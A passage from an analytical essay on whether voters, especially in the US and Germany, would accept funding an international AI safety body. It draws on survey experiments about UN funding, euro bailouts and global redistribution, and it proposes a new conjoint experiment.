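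People then said whether American funding should rise, fall or stay the same, on a five-point scale. The text about costs lowered support by 0.155 points, and 7.5 percent more respondents wanted to cut funding. The text about influence raised support by 0.101 points, but chance could fairly easily produce an effect of this size. People who read both texts answered much like those who had read neither. The texts were short and named no politician, so a real campaign could well have a larger effect.

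The text about costs mainly put off liberals, although Brutger and Clark had expected it to put off conservatives more. Conservatives were less willing to fund the organisations to begin with. They reacted better to hearing about American influence, which liberals tended to find unfair. In a follow-up experiment, conservatives favoured paying more to secure American influence, and liberals who learned that money buys influence preferred to cut funding.

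Giving the United States a permanent veto over an AI body might win over American conservatives, but it could lose American liberals and people in other countries. These views can also change with the president. Donald Trump was in office during the first experiment, and some liberals may have disliked the idea of his influence. Brutger and Clark doubt this explanation, because the text made liberals see the organisations as less fair without clearly lowering their trust in them.

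### Majorities for much larger transfers

Other surveys find strong support for sending money abroad. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey of 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents were asked about a worldwide price on carbon emissions that would fund equal cash payments to everyone. Most people in rich countries would lose money because they tend to emit more. Three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the scheme even though they understood its cost to them. Fabre and colleagues also found strong majorities in surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries.

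*International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes several checks on whether people express support merely to look generous. In a list experiment, people say only how many policies on a list they support, not which ones. Some lists include the carbon scheme and others don't, so the researchers can estimate support for it without anyone revealing their opinion of it. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a real petition, and political programmes did better when they included the scheme or a global tax on millionaires.

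Support for aid is similarly high. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) draws on a survey in 18 countries from January and February 2026. In the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, 73.5 percent supported "a policy of rich countries contributing 0.5% of their GDP" as aid to the governments of poor countries.

Governments have been moving away from global redistribution. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and more Britons supported the decision than opposed it. Fabre and colleagues conclude that public opinion is not why global redistribution is missing from political debate, but that may be true only when nobody is campaigning against it. People can sincerely support a policy and still give it up when a politician offers something they want more, and surveys about a single policy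 don't usually include that offer.

### Why people resist

Self-interest explains little of the opposition to transfers. In the 2012 German survey, Bechtel and colleagues compared people by income, employment, their industry's dependence on trade and other signs of who might gain or lose from the bailouts. Most of these factors made hardly any difference to support for the bailouts. Young people, who would have to repay any money Germany borrowed, were not the most opposed. *Financial Bailouts*, a page on Hainmueller's website, reports similar results from four large European economies. Left- and right-leaning voters there disagreed mainly because they expected different consequences from leaving the crisis to the market.

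People's sense of connection to the wider world was a much better predictor. As a measure of altruism, respondents were entered in a raffle for a €100 voucher and said how much of it they would give to charity if they won. Those who pledged more than half were 12 percentage points less likely to oppose the bailouts than those who pledged nothing. As a measure of cosmopolitanism, respondents said whether they found national and international events more interesting than local ones. The most cosmopolitan group was about 30 points less likely to oppose the bailouts than the least cosmopolitan. These are correlations, so reading more foreign news would not necessarily make someone more generous.

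Party loyalty mattered too. Supporters of the Left Party were about 10 points more likely to oppose the bailouts than supporters of Chancellor Merkel's conservatives, and supporters of far-right parties were about 20 points more likely, so opposition did not follow the usual left-right divide. An AI body could also face opposition from both groups, with the left objecting to its closeness to large companies and the far right to its foreign inspectors.

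Distrust of recipients seems to matter less than one might expect. Support in the 18-country survey was about the same whether the question described aid to governments or aid to individuals, although people who thought that foreign governments would waste or steal aid should prefer to give it directly to the poor. German voters were most hostile to bailouts for Greece, whose troubles German newspapers had covered very unfavourably, but their support differed little between recipient countries. Distrust could still become a problem after a scandal, and auditing each grant would help to prevent one.

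Loss of control is harder to measure, because most experiments on money don't vary who makes the decisions. After the 2016 referendum, a large poll by the Conservative peer Michael Ashcroft gave people who had voted to leave the EU four possible reasons for their vote. Almost half chose the principle that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain, and only 6 percent chose trade and the economy. Payments to the EU were not on the list, so the poll can't show that control mattered more than money, but it does show that control can be a powerful motive even for people who expect no economic gain. Fathom's finding about American control over AGI suggests the same.

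### Terms that could raise support

A cap on the budget would be easy to promise and would address the fear that a small payment will keep growing. The euro crisis gave that fear some basis. In March 2010, governments agreed on a €22 billion safety net for Greece, and by early May the sum had risen to €110 billion. The German experiment varied the size of the contribution but didn't test a cap, so it is only indirect evidence that one would help.

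Conditions on the recipients raise support if voters find them reasonable. Germans liked bailouts that required spending cuts but disliked those that required the recipient to dismiss public workers. The dislike came from left-wing voters, whose support fell by more than 6 points when the recipient had to dismiss 35 percent of its public workers. Requiring a new AI institute to pass a practical test before it receives the rest of its grant should be popular with both left-wing and right-wing voters, since nobody has to lose a job. One proposal in Fabre and colleagues' surveys similarly reserved the revenue of a global tax for poor countries that met international standards for climate action.

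The evidence is strongest for reciprocity. Germans wanted others to contribute more even when this saved Germany nothing. In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found something similar for climate treaties in an experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support was higher when more countries took part, when costs were lower and divided according to a familiar idea of fairness, and when a country that missed its target faced a small penalty. People can thus support sanctions that might fall on their own country, at least if the sanctions are mild and apply to everyone.

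An AI body limited to the countries that signed the September Call would have trouble winning public acceptance. Voters in Germany would pay a larger share while the two countries with most of the frontier developers paid nothing. Charging states by computing capacity would create the opposite problem, because Americans would learn that they were paying three quarters of the budget. The ordinary UN scale of contributions looks safer for public opinion too.

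Supporters of an AI body should probably present it as protection for their own country. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents cared far more about safety than about whether rules were national or international, so "this will warn us about dangerous models" is likely to persuade more people than "this will strengthen global cooperation". But none of these experiments compared such messages, and a body that prevents a disaster may have little evidence that it did.

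The bailout experiment gives some reason to doubt that making companies pay would win votes. Many people blamed banks for the crisis, yet opposition was higher when private investors had to accept large losses. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that Germans feared the damage would spread from German banks to the rest of the economy. Americans could worry that a levy on AI companies would help Chinese competitors. A levy should be more popular in countries without a frontier developer, where it would look like a charge on rich foreigners. The popularity of a global tax on millionaires also suggests that people like taxes that others pay.

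### Does a small budget solve the problem?

A body with a budget of $300 million a year would cost each person in the paying countries a tiny fraction of the amounts people considered in the experiments. The figures below are each country's payment divided by its population.

| Payment | Cost per resident |
|---|---|
| Germany's contribution to the cheapest bailout package in the experiment | About €1,500, once |
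| American aid at 0.5 percent of GDP | About $450 a year |
| American payments to the UN, as the experiment described them | About $30 a year |
| The American share of the AI body on the UN scale | About 19 cents a year |
| The German share if only the September signatories pay | About $1.14 a year |

The bailouts were mostly loans and guarantees, so Germany could hope to get much of the money back. Even so, the amounts are so far apart that German voters' strong reaction to an extra €295 billion gives no reason to expect a noticeable reaction to the $17 million Germany would pay for the AI body on the UN scale. If three quarters of people in rich countries really support aid at 0.5 percent of GDP, the cost alone should not stop them from supporting an AI body.

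But voters rarely work out what a budget costs per person. In a 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up 26 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1 percent. An opponent of the AI body could truthfully say that the United States paid more than any other country and provided over a fifth of the budget. Brutger and Clark's respondents read almost the same thing about the UN, although the American payment to the AI body would be about 150 times smaller. Their text gave the amount and the share together, so it is unclear which one respondents disliked. If it was the share, a small budget would not help much.

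Obeying the body could also cost citizens far more than funding it. Suppose 50 million people in a country use a model and would each pay $5 a month more for its successor. If the body's safety rules delay the successor by three months, these users lose $750 million in value, more than twice the body's annual budget. Some companies would also lose sales. Voters might accept such a delay for safety, but Fathom found Americans split on the related question of whether developers should have to verify child safety before launch or could release sooner and monitor afterwards. Fathom also found that agreement on safeguards broke down where people saw a risk to American competitiveness.

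Objections about sovereignty would therefore probably carry over to AI much more than those about cost. They would be strongest in the United States and China, and against an international power to stop a model, but weaker against shared test methods or incident reports, which most voters would never notice. Citizens would probably resist less if a national authority stopped a model at the body's request than if foreign officials gave the order themselves, though no experiment has compared the two.

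A new conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposed bodies, could test most of this fairly cheaply. It could vary the yearly cost per person between 20 cents and $10, whether the United States and China both take part, whether states or companies pay, and whether the national government or the international body makes the final decision to delay a model. Respondents should also be able to reject both proposals, because if they have to pick one, proposals win half the time on average even when most people dislike them. Half of the respondents could first read an opponent's argument about foreign control. If that argument lowered support as much at 20 cents as at $10, that would be good evidence that governments can't overcome the objection by keeping the budget small.
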